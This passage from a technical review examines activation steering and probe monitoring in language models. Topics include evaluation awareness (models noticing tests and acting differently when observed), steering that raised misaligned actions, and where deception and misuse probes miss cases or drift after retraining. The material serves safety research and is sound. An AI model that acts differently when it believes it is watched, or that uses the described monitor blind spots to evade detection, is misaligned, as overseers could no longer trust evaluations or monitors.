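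Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a much more capable model, compares internal signals with the model's stated views. It uses three directions, computed from prompts about being in a test, having outputs monitored, and behaving differently when observed. Anthropic took the highest score on each direction across 300 tokens of a transcript and averaged the three scores. It also asked the model how likely each transcript was to be a synthetic evaluation.

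Both measures worked best on fully simulated scenarios. The probes did not distinguish scenarios derived from real coding sessions from the sessions themselves, and the model's ratings did not distinguish invented scenarios in a working coding environment from real use. Anthropic attributes this disagreement to the real transcripts used for comparison, so it may not be evidence of two separate signals. Transcripts that Sonnet 5 had not produced scored as more test-like than its own sessions on the probes, but as less test-like in the model's ratings. The card also does not report the three directions separately, so it is unclear whether they agree with one another.

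Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a different method, a natural language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. In a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user, the descriptions included "reward-model scoring example", although neither the prompts nor the replies mentioned grading. Most of the transcripts examined came from an early snapshot, and Anthropic selected them because monitoring had flagged them as concerning. The card gives no overall rate of unspoken awareness of being tested, and the descriptions do not identify directions, so they cannot be used to count dimensions.

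### Artificial, graded or without consequences

"This is a test" can mean that the text looks artificial, that someone is grading the reply, or that the model's actions have no real consequences.

| Situation | Looks artificial? | Graded? | Real consequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice benchmark | Yes | Yes | No |
| Realistic test with a hidden grader | No | Yes | No |
| Customer chat scored for quality | No | Yes | Yes |
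| Developer trying a tool on dummy data | Yes | No | No |
| Real request in a rigid template | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ordinary chat | No | No | Yes |

A benchmark question and an ordinary chat differ in all three respects, so contrasting them cannot separate the three.

Nayan and colleagues found behavioural evidence against a single scale running from test to real use. They gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. Telling the models that the situation was real lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 12.2%, and telling them that a grader would assess the reply lowered it to 13.2%. If compliance rose or fell steadily along a single scale, the two framings should have had opposite effects. However, both framings may make a request sound more serious, and the experiment did not measure which directions they affected.

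Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes the most detailed steering experiment. Anthropic chose 14 vectors that might represent or support evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder latents for subjects such as fake content, fiction, machine-generated text, and living in a simulation. The other four came from pairs of prompts that contrasted, for example, a fictional scenario with a real one, or testing with an ordinary conversation.

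The researchers steered the model away from each of the 14 vectors in 100 invented scenarios that gave it a chance to act unethically. Without steering, it mentioned being in a test more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. Steering away from any of the vectors made it mention tests less. For some vectors, the rate of misaligned actions also rose, to at most 8 to 9%, but for others it stayed at zero. Steering along ten random latents reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misaligned actions. The effect also depended on the scenarios. The rate of misaligned actions rose to a few percent in tests of research sabotage but did not rise in tests of financial crime.

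Anthropic suspects that both evaluation awareness and the tendencies it affects are "complex and multidimensional". But a single direction could also produce these results if the 14 vectors overlapped with it to different degrees, and if a small shift stopped the model from mentioning a test but only a larger one changed its actions. Every vector would then reduce mentions, while only those with the most overlap would increase misaligned actions. A vector that changed the model's actions without affecting what it said about tests would be evidence against this explanation, but none of the 14 did so in the main experiment. Anthropic also did not scale the four prompt-pair vectors to equal length, and differences of a few cases in 100 may be due to chance.

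In a smaller model, steering had the opposite effect on safety. Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B at three layers, using directions that distinguish tests from real use. Steering towards "evaluation" made the model comply with harmful requests more often, and steering towards "deployment" less often, with shifts of about 7.5 percentage points. Random vectors had no such effect. Perhaps the Llama direction mainly represents a benchmark without real consequences, while the Claude vectors represent a test of the model's conduct. The two models may also respond differently to the same representation.

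Nayan and colleagues compared six measures across 37 open models, including how well a model recognised test transcripts, how well a probe worked and how much framing changed the model's compliance. Only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. They conclude that evaluation awareness has at least three weakly related parts. As with sycophancy, one name may cover several behaviours, but correlations across models cannot show how many directions any one model uses. For example, two models could represent tests along the same single direction but differ in how strongly it affects their answers.

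### Tests for a second direction

Most of these studies fit one direction at each layer and do not test whether a second adds anything. Anthropic used several vectors but did not report how many were needed. Heidari and colleagues list interventions with several directions as future work. To show that a second direction adds something, a study would have to find that it improves detection on new prompts, or improves both inducing and suppressing test-related behaviour, beyond the most that the best single direction can achieve. Finding another direction that predicts the label would not be enough, as iterative nullspace projection showed for gender.

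Researchers could separate evaluation awareness from format by placing the same requests in test and real-use settings, in several formats, so that neither topic nor source predicts the label. A direction learned in one format should tell tests from real use in the others. If it failed, the model might have a different direction for each format, or it might represent only the formats. Learning a direction from some formats and trying it on new ones would help distinguish these explanations, since a direction for test context should transfer.

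Researchers could test whether a model has separate directions for artificial-looking text, grading and the absence of consequences by using prompts like those in the table and varying one property at a time. Each direction would have to track its own property when the other two were held constant. Steering along the grading direction, for example, should change whether the model predicts that it will be graded, but not whether it predicts that its actions will have real effects. Researchers would also need to ablate each direction and check that the other two properties could still be detected, because small cosines between the directions would not prove them separate.

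Spoken and unspoken awareness are the hardest to compare, because researchers need a way to identify a model that recognises a test but does not mention it. Hua and colleagues created a possible case by training a model on documents that described it as adding type hints (labels for the kinds of data a program handles) to Python code in tests but not in deployment. A steering vector could make this model act as though it were deployed. Researchers could compute one direction from replies that mention a test and another from replies that contain type hints but do not mention a test, after controlling for the coding style itself. If both kinds of awareness share a direction, ablating either computed direction should reduce both the mentions and the type hints. If ablating the spoken direction stopped only the mentions, at least part of the unspoken awareness would lie outside that direction.

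## What the number of dimensions means for steering

Someone who wants a model to flatter users less or stop refusing harmless requests has to decide how many directions to change and how far to move along each. Both choices depend on whether one direction controls the behaviour, several separable directions do, or the behaviour has a curved structure that no fixed set of vectors fits well.

### When one vector is enough

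If one direction controls a behaviour, a developer needs only one contrast set, one vector and one steering strength. Refusal of harmful requests comes closest to this, with a steering dimensionality of one in the two models that Wang and colleagues tested.

The drawback is that steering along a direction also changes every other behaviour that depends on it. Adding a vector of length α moves an activation by αc along any other direction whose cosine with the vector is c, so if a behaviour's direction has a cosine of 0.3, the activation moves 30% as far along it. The directions for refusal and over-refusal overlap enough that steering to increase refusal usually increases over-refusal too.

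A developer can sometimes avoid this by steering along a different direction. Aamir and Bin Adil describe a study that used vectors for doubtful and scrutinising personas. These vectors reduced sycophancy 68 to 98% as much as a dedicated sycophancy vector did, and the model stayed accurate when the user was right. They were largely independent of the sycophancy vector, so steering along a behaviour's own direction isn't always the best way to change it.

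Another option is to keep the vector but apply it selectively. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on replacing flat refusals with constructive alternatives, reviews several ways to do this. CAST steers towards refusal only when it detects a particular pattern in the activations. AdaSteer sets the steering strength using both a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. A second direction can therefore help determine when to steer, even if one is enough to cause refusal.

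### What extra directions cost

Separable behaviours, such as agreement and praise, can each have their own vector. But each vector needs a contrast set that isolates its behaviour, and the strengths may have to be tuned together. With ten strengths to try per vector, testing every combination for five vectors takes 100,000 runs, compared with ten runs for a single vector.

Ablating extra directions can also damage the model's output. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 3B's replies began to lose coherence when they ablated three or five directions. This lowered the success rate even for safety refusal, which ablating one direction already suppressed. Removing random directions had little effect in experiments by Winninger and by Belrose and colleagues, so the number of directions alone probably doesn't explain the damage. Directions extracted from a contrast set are more likely to carry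 information that the model uses for other purposes.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured such damage for 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with two and nine billion parameters. The targets were 500 concepts from a list of sparse autoencoder latents. Damage generally grew with steering strength. No activation steering method beat a written prompt at expressing the target concepts without causing more damage on average across eleven measures.

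The table shows results for the smaller model on 50 of the concepts. An AI judge scored each quality from 0 to 2, and each figure is the change from the unsteered model's score. The last column is the average over Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Loss of fluency in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
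| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| One learned direction (ReFT-r1) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Learned subspace (LoReFT) | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Steering with the learned subspace produced stronger expression of the concepts than steering with either single direction and reduced fluency less, but the replies were less relevant to the request. So adding directions doesn't always do more damage overall. But the methods also differ in how they learn, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding dimensions. The results also may not apply to refusal, which a difference in means controls well.

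Some weak interventions improved scores on unrelated tasks, and reversing the vector removed the improvement or made scores worse. This suggests that side effects come partly from directions that different concepts share, as the cosine calculation predicts, and not only from disturbing the model.

### A straight step on a circle

A steering vector moves an activation in a straight line. If the model's normal activations lie on a curve, steering can produce an activation that rarely occurs without steering.

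Suppose the seven weekdays sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. Monday and Wednesday are then about 103 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them lies at a distance from the centre of

cos(103°/2) = 0.62

A path along the circle from Monday to Wednesday stays at radius 1 and passes through Tuesday. The midpoint of a straight line between them also points towards Tuesday but is 38% closer to the centre. Gupta and colleagues found that activations also move towards the centre when a sentence leaves the day uncertain, so later layers may process the straight midpoint as an uncertain day. The midpoint gets closer to the centre as the days get further apart, and is at radius 0.22 for days three apart.

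Using the same vector from different starting points causes a bigger problem. The vector from Monday to Wednesday should shift any day two days later, but it has a different effect when the starting point is another day.

| Starting day | Two days later | Where the vector leads | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Wednesday | Wednesday | 1.00 |
| Thursday | Saturday | Closest to Thursday | 2.55 |
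| Friday | Sunday | Closest to Thursday | 2.19 |

Adding the vector to Thursday still gives Thursday, though far outside the circle, and adding it to Friday moves it back by a day. Averaging over all the starting days doesn't help, because each day is the start of one step and the end of another, so the seven vectors for "two days later" add up to zero. A difference in means would therefore find no direction, even though rotating every activation by 103 degrees would move every day forward by two.

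*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) reports that, in seven models and four concept datasets, probes worked about as well when every activation had the same length, and length alone predicted almost nothing. These results don't settle whether the loss of radius matters, because they concern distance from the origin of activation space, and the centre of a weekday circle need not be at the origin. A straight step across the circle could change the distance to its centre considerably while barely changing the activation's total length.

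### Experiments with straight and curved steering

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* compares steering along a curve with steering along a straight line in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered simple questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced its activation with each of 50 points between one answer's average activation and another's, along either their fitted curve or a straight line.

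They also fitted a curve to the model's normal answer probabilities and measured how far the steered probabilities strayed from this curve over the whole path. Lower scores mean more natural output.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved paths scored 2.8 times better on average. Probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curved paths, but it jumped between non-adjacent days along the straight ones, where an unrelated word sometimes became more likely than any day.

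The straight and curved paths begin and end at the same points, so following the curve helps only with partial changes. A developer who just wants the model to answer "Friday" instead of "Tuesday" can move the activation straight to Friday's average. Stopping between neighbouring days is of doubtful value, because there is evidence that the ring has discrete states.

Partial changes are more clearly useful in *The Shape of Beliefs*. Llama 3.2 1B read long lists of numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and learned to predict numbers with about the same average and spread. The researchers then tried to move its predictions from an average of 300 towards 700 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Steering in a straight line to an average of 500 spread the predictions much too widely, while steering along a fitted curve kept the standard deviation close to 100. For comparison, an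 even mixture of the two original distributions would have an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. The paper shows the effect in plots but gives no overall effect size.

Personas are closer to the behaviours that safety researchers want to control. In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) collected activations for about 2,000 personas in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They steered between pairs of personas along straight lines and along curves that stayed near other personas in the collection. Where the two routes differed most, the curves gave more consistent replies at the intermediate points. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average similarity between replies was 0.58 with straight lines and 0.72 with curves, and the gains were similar in the other two models. Where the routes nearly coincided, they performed about equally well.

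Most of the gain seems to come from staying near activations that the model actually produces. A simpler method, rotating from one persona to the other, avoids the loss of length along a straight line but raised the Llama score only to 0.60. Another simpler method, stepping through a chain of real personas without smoothing the path, raised it to 0.67.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied curved steering to safety-relevant behaviours. The method adds products of an activation's entries as extra coordinates, takes a straight step in a reduced version of this larger space, and converts the result back into an ordinary activation. In the original space, the step is curved, and its direction and length depend on the starting point. The paper compared this method with difference-in-means steering on two-option questions about four behaviours, including corrigibility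 (willingness to accept correction). The table gives the largest rise in the probability of the answer matching the behaviour, in percentage points.

| Model and method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Self-awareness | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, straight | 16 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, curved | 47 | 28 | 24 | 17 |
| Phi-3.5 mini, straight | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
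| Phi-3.5 mini, curved | 14.9 | 6.7 | 25.4 | 93.4 |

Curved steering had the larger effect in seven of the eight comparisons, but the straight baseline may have been too weak in Phi. It moved each of the four behaviours by less than three points there, yet it raised scores for four tones (humour, rudeness, excitement and sadness) by 61 to 90 points out of 100. The two methods measure steering strength in different spaces, so equal settings do not necessarily produce interventions of equal size. Curved steering also did no better overall on the four tones. It was ahead on one in Llama and two in Phi, and in Llama it raised rudeness by only 26 points, compared with 86 for the straight vector.

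Even a real advantage would not prove that these behaviours lie on curves. When Raval and colleagues divided Llama's corrigibility activations into clusters, each cluster had its own best vector, and these vectors differed considerably from the overall one. A curve would produce this pattern, but so would several separate groups, each with its own straight direction. Their direct measure of curvature also lengthens paths through regions with little data, so gaps between groups can look like bends.

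Among these studies, only *Curveball Steering* tested behaviours from safety evaluations, in two models with fewer than four billion parameters. None tested refusal, sycophancy or deception. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal and sycophancy as subjects for future work and do not assume that sycophancy has a comparable shape. They could fit their curves because they already knew the order of the days, but refusals have no known order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) proposes learning the curve from activations without ordered labels, which would remove this obstacle if it worked for concepts with a less clear order.

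### Why one vector works on some inputs and fails on others

Steering results are usually averages, which can hide large differences between inputs. In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors which worked on average had little effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. They could not steer some behaviours at all, and vectors often transferred poorly when the prompt changed.

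Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied what makes steering unreliable in Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of two-option questions about behaviour and personality. Each question gives a difference between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Steering was more reliable when the differences pointed in similar directions and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector.

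The less the differences agree with one another, the less closely the steering vector matches each of them. If many differences have equal length and an average cosine of c with one another, their average cosine with the steering vector is √c. This is 0.77 when c = 0.6 but only 0.32 when c = 0.1, in which case some differences may well have a negative cosine with the vector. Braun concludes that a straight direction is a poor approximation of some behaviours. Low agreement doesn't establish that a behaviour's representation is curved, because it could also come from several straight directions or from noise in a weakly represented behaviour.

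Braun also computed vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Reliability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour than on which of these vectors one chooses.

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why steering affects inputs differently, while still treating concepts as straight directions. For each input, they define an axis from its current activation to one that expresses the target concept. A steering vector averaged over many inputs usually points partly along this axis and partly perpendicular to it. Because concepts overlap, the perpendicular part also strengthens or weakens other concepts, which may help or hinder the target depending on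 what the input already contains.

Suppose inputs A and B have the same axis, and the steering vector is (1, 0.5), where the first entry is the part along the axis and the second is the perpendicular part. The perpendicular part helps in A, where the concept appears if the sum of the two entries is at least 1.2. It hinders in B, where the first entry minus the second must be at least 1.2. The vector therefore produces the concept in A, where the sum is 1.5, but not in B, where the difference is 0.5.

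| | Strength needed with the full vector | Strength needed without the perpendicular part |
|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Input B | 2.4 | 1.2 |

A strength of 1 works on A but fails on B, although the vector makes the same angle with both axes. Raising the strength to 2.4 would work on both but push A three times as far as necessary.

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on 100 concepts, mainly in Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. In the main Gemma results, shrinking the perpendicular part made the concept appear later but kept the output coherent at higher strengths, so the perpendicular part contributes to both the steering effect and the loss of coherence. They also found that inputs with similar axes did not tend to need similar steering strengths (a correlation of −0.034). The hypothesis predicts this, but noise in measuring when a concept first appears would also lower the correlation.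 Their vectors targeted general concepts, so it isn't clear how much of the unreliability in steering safety behaviours has the same cause.

*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) instead attributes steering failures to sharp curvature in the loss, meaning that the loss changes abruptly as an activation moves in certain directions. This can happen even if the concept itself lies on a straight line.

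### Whether good control makes the rest unimportant

This evidence could mean that if a single vector reliably changes a behaviour, the remaining geometry matters little in practice. Curved steering gave no clear benefit between personas whose straight and curved routes nearly coincided, and straight vectors often did better on tone. Imprecise steps may also work. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes regions that draw nearby activations back as they pass through the layers, including distinct regions along refusal directions, so a straight step that ends near the right region could be enough. The paper's steering method, which accounts for these regions, beat fixed-strength steering when switching between English and Chinese, but that result does not cover refusal.

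The opposing reading is that steering that works on one set of inputs hides distinctions that matter on others. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the direction that stopped safety refusals had little effect on refusals caused by an instruction, and a test set without instructed refusals would not have revealed this. Checking only the target behaviour isn't enough either. In Yang and colleagues' results, steering with the difference in means expressed the concepts about as strongly in the other four languages as in English, but the loss of fluency more than doubled.

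Both readings can be right about different inputs, so a developer needs to find out which inputs a vector fails on. One way is to keep the vector and its strength the same and record the effect on each new input, not only the average. If the failures are mostly in one kind of input, such as requests in one language or refusals for one reason, a second direction or a conditional rule may correct them. If they are scattered among inputs that look alike, as Gao and colleagues' results suggest, another fixed direction is unlikely to help much, and the steering would have to adapt to each input.

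## What the number of dimensions means for monitoring

A monitor reads a model's activations as the model processes a request or writes a reply, and flags those that resemble the activations for, say, a harmful request. Monitoring a behaviour can take more directions than steering it, because a developer needs only one working direction to make a model refuse, whereas a detector has to respond to every kind of refusal. Monitoring can also take fewer directions. In the earlier toy model that refuses on either of two signals, one direction is enough to detect every refusal, but stopping them all requires ablating two.

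### How a probe can miss a third of the cases

Take the toy example again, with type A refusals at (2, 1), type B at (2, −1) and harmless prompts at (0, 0), but suppose that each entry also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5. A developer who has only type A examples fits a probe along type A's direction and sets the threshold midway between type A and harmless prompts. Type A scores 2.24 on average and type B 1.34, so the threshold is 1.12. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the probe misses

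type A: Φ((1.12 − 2.24)/0.5) = Φ(−2.24) ≈ 1%

type B: Φ((1.12 − 1.34)/0.5) = Φ(−0.45) ≈ 33%

A developer with examples of both types would use the pooled direction and a threshold of 1. Both types score 2 on average, and the probe misses Φ(−2), or about 2%, of each. It raises slightly more false alarms than the type A probe (2.3% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.3%), but the type A probe still misses 25% of type B when its threshold is lowered to allow as many false alarms. Both probes use a single direction, so the improvement comes entirely from the training data.

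AUROC would hardly reveal the problem. The type A probe separates type B refusals from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.97 because type B refusals nearly always score higher, but they don't score high enough to cross a threshold chosen for type A.

One direction works well here because the two types share a large component. The next table compares this case with two others in which the types share no component. It gives the average proportion of refusals missed when each detector flags 2.3% of harmless prompts. The detector in the last column uses two probes, one along each type's direction, and raises an alarm if either fires.

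| Positions of the two types | Best single direction | One probe per type |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) and (2, −1) | 2% | 1% |
| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 20% | 4% |
| (0, 2) and (0, −2) | 51% | 4% |

In the last row, the types lie on opposite sides of the harmless prompts. The difference in means is zero, and a single direction can catch at most one type. A non-linear detector could catch both by squaring the second entry, which gives the same alarms as the two probes.

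False alarms add up as the number of separate probes grows. If ten probes each independently flag 1% of harmless prompts, together they flag 9.6%. To keep the total at 1%, each probe can flag only 0.1%, which requires higher thresholds and so causes more misses.

### One deception probe or several

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared general and specialised probes for deception in Gemma 2 9B. Like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, they trained each probe on simple facts stated under honest or deceptive instructions. Some instructions described a particular kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. On ten datasets of deceptive replies, a probe trained with a standard instruction had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe reached 0.721, and choosing the most suitable specialised probe for each dataset raised the average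 to 0.797.

Some of this gain comes from choosing the probes after seeing the results. The average also leaves out the false alarms that the other probes would raise if they all ran at once, so it doesn't show how well a combined alarm would work. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. One direction was enough for almost every dataset once the training data included that kind of deception.

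### Whether more complex probes generalise better

Google DeepMind has faced this problem in a deployed system. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, but the tests included prompts of up to about a million tokens that were mostly ordinary code.

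A probe gives every token a score, and probe designs differ in how they combine these scores. A basic linear probe averages them. An attention probe first passes each activation through a small non-linear network, then takes a weighted average with weights that depend on the activations. The group's preferred design takes this weighted average within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest window's score.

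| Probe | Harmful long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Attention, highest window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |

The first two probes read a single direction, so the 99% miss rate is not evidence that harmful requests need more dimensions. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a request of 900 tokens contributes only 0.1% of the average. Using the highest moving average avoids this dilution, but a long harmless prompt then has many more chances to trigger a false alarm.

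The attention probe has far more capacity than the linear one, but it missed 88% of the harmful long prompts until its training data included some. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, so Kramár and colleagues preferred a design that could learn from short ones.

Capacity may still have helped on harmful conversations with several turns, where the attention probe missed 36%, compared with 63% for the averaging linear probe. But the linear probe may have been a weak baseline. On a separate collection of datasets, where training and test examples came from the same source, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, while an earlier logistic regression, also linear, reached 0.95. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. The attention probe reached 0.98, so its advantage over a well-trained linear probe was much smaller than its advantage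 over theirs.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, isolated the effect of capacity better, because all their probes used the same average of each prompt's activations. Their polynomial probe extends a linear one with products of entries:

score = b + wᵀx + xᵀWx + higher-order terms

The matrix W lets the score depend on pairs of entries, including the square needed to detect harmful types on opposite sides of the harmless prompts. The probes were trained on a large set of harmful and harmless prompts in four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Their performance is reported as F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

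On the benchmark's test set, the full polynomial scored between 0.04 and 1.35 points out of 100 higher than the linear probe. Both kinds of probe scored about 9 to 13 points lower on this test set than on held-out training data, so the change of prompts affected scores far more than the choice of probe. Gains on some kinds of harm were larger than the average. In Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose by almost ten points on requests for private information and on social stereotypes.

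The polynomial also did better on prompts from other sources. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, it caught 82% of the toxic messages and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the harmless ones, compared with 79% and 12.5% for the linear probe. More than half the messages it flagged were still harmless, because few messages in the set were toxic. Oldfield and colleagues attribute many of the errors to different labelling standards, which extra dimensions would not correct.

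Extra probe capacity did not improve detection of unfamiliar lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several kinds of probe on labelled lies and tested them on four other deception scenarios in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Average AUROC was 0.47 for logistic regression, 0.48 for a probe restricted to a two-dimensional truth subspace and 0.42 for a quadratic probe. Probes trained on each scenario averaged 0.93, but the comparison isn't exact because they used activations from a follow-up question about whether the last reply was deceptive.

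The averages near 0.5 combine results well above and well below chance. In a later layer, the logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model tried to convince a user of something false about itself, but 0.13 when the model denied having hazardous knowledge. In the second scenario, the probe usually ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. A more flexible boundary cannot correct this unless the training data show that the relationship reverses.

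Together, these results suggest broadening a probe's training data before making the probe more complex. A more complex probe is more likely to help when the data already cover the relevant kinds of behaviour but no single direction separates them all from harmless examples.

### Monitors in deployed models

Google uses probes informed by this work in user-facing versions of Gemini. A probe can also decide clear cases itself and pass uncertain ones to a language model. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, passing on about 8% of prompts produced fewer errors than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide.

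Anthropic has also deployed probes that flag possible misuse of Claude in real time, according to Fortune (2026). Cyber Security News reports that the company developed six probes for cybersecurity alone when it released Claude Opus 4.6. A developer may want separate probes for different kinds of misuse even if one direction could detect them all, so six probes don't necessarily correspond to six dimensions.

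Monitors can also combine layers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a linear probe that reads every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe uses a separate direction at each layer, so a dimension count from one layer doesn't describe it. It worked best when combined with a small separate classifier. The tests used an alarm threshold at which the system would refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats.

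### Where each kind of monitor is blind

A single-direction probe misses behaviour that shifts activations only at right angles to its direction, and raises false alarms on anything harmless that shifts activations along that direction. For example, a monitor that uses the refusal direction to detect harmful requests can miss those the model recognises as harmful but accepts. Adding a second stage to review uncertain cases only partly solves this, because if an unfamiliar kind of request scores the same as harmless prompts, it never reaches that stage.

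A monitor with one probe per kind can miss kinds that nobody included. The existing probes may still catch many cases of an omitted kind if it shares a component with the known ones, as the type A probe caught two thirds of type B. Adding more probes for known kinds will not help detect a kind that shares nothing with them. A pooled probe can miss most cases of a rare kind when a common kind dominates its training data, and this is harder to notice because the common kind can also dominate its test scores. Reporting the miss rate for each kind separately would reveal the problem.

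A curved arrangement would be hardest for linear probes. Suppose a behaviour formed a ring of radius 2 around the harmless prompts. A single probe with a threshold of 1 would catch only about a third of the ring, the part within 60 degrees of the probe's direction. A detector that measured distance from the centre could catch the whole ring. No safety-relevant concept is known to have this shape, so this possibility is not yet a reason to prefer non-linear monitors.

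### When the model changes

Developers often train a model further after fitting a probe to it, which can move the activations that the probe reads. The angle by which the concept's direction turns doesn't reliably show whether the probe still works. Suppose activations average (2, 0) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones, with the same noise as before, and a probe reads the first entry with a threshold of 1. If further training moves the harmful average to (2, 1.2), the direction between the two averages turns by 31 degrees, but the probe's scores stay the same. If training instead adds 1 to the first entry of every activation, the direction and the AUROC don't change, but the false alarm rate rises from 2% to 50%.

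*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports both effects in real models. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The direction between harmful and harmless prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words.

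In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation between the groups. They would have kept only 82 to 86% if the turn alone determined the loss, which suggests that part of the turn was at right angles to what the probes measure. But false alarms increased, which a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless requests that sound alarming, taken from another benchmark, in the base models and 38 to 68% in the reasoning models.

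Moving a probe to an unrelated model requires translating its direction. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) did this for six models by fitting a rotation to their activations on 600 unlabelled sentences. Difference-in-means probes for several properties of the prompt, such as whether it was unsafe, kept at least 94% of their above-chance AUROC. Those for unsafe prompts reached an AUROC of 0.97 after the move, compared with 0.91 for logistic regression probes. Logistic regression puts more weight on directions in which the original model's activations vary little, and those directions transferred less well.

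The sycophancy probes transferred worse. On the new model, the difference-in-means probe had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.78 for one trained on that model, and logistic regression had 0.62, compared with 0.82. Part of the loss arose because the models gave in to the user on different prompts, not because of geometry. Whether a reply is sycophantic depends on the model, unlike whether a request is harmful, so a behavioural probe needs labels from the new model.

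A probe that stops working does not show what has changed either. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), a probe scored 0.77 to 0.83 with the original prompt but only 0.16 to 0.73 after researchers adapted the prompt to the task. Padding of the same length lowered the score by a similar amount, so much of the decline may have come from the longer input. A monitor that reads generated text can also give different results for the same model, because the text can vary with how the model is served (*Same Probe, Different Numbers*, 2026).

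Refitting a failed probe helps to show why it failed. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that a fixed probe can become unreliable during further training while a newly fitted one still detects the property. If a new probe works where the old one fails, the information is still present but is represented differently. If both fail, the model may no longer represent the property linearly at that layer, or the labels may no longer describe the model's behaviour.

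Each probe needs its own check, because the direction for one kind of behaviour can move while the others stay in place. The check should use labelled examples of the behaviour that probe detects, at the threshold the monitor uses. Harmless traffic alone can reveal a rise in false alarms, but not whether the monitor has started to miss harmful cases.
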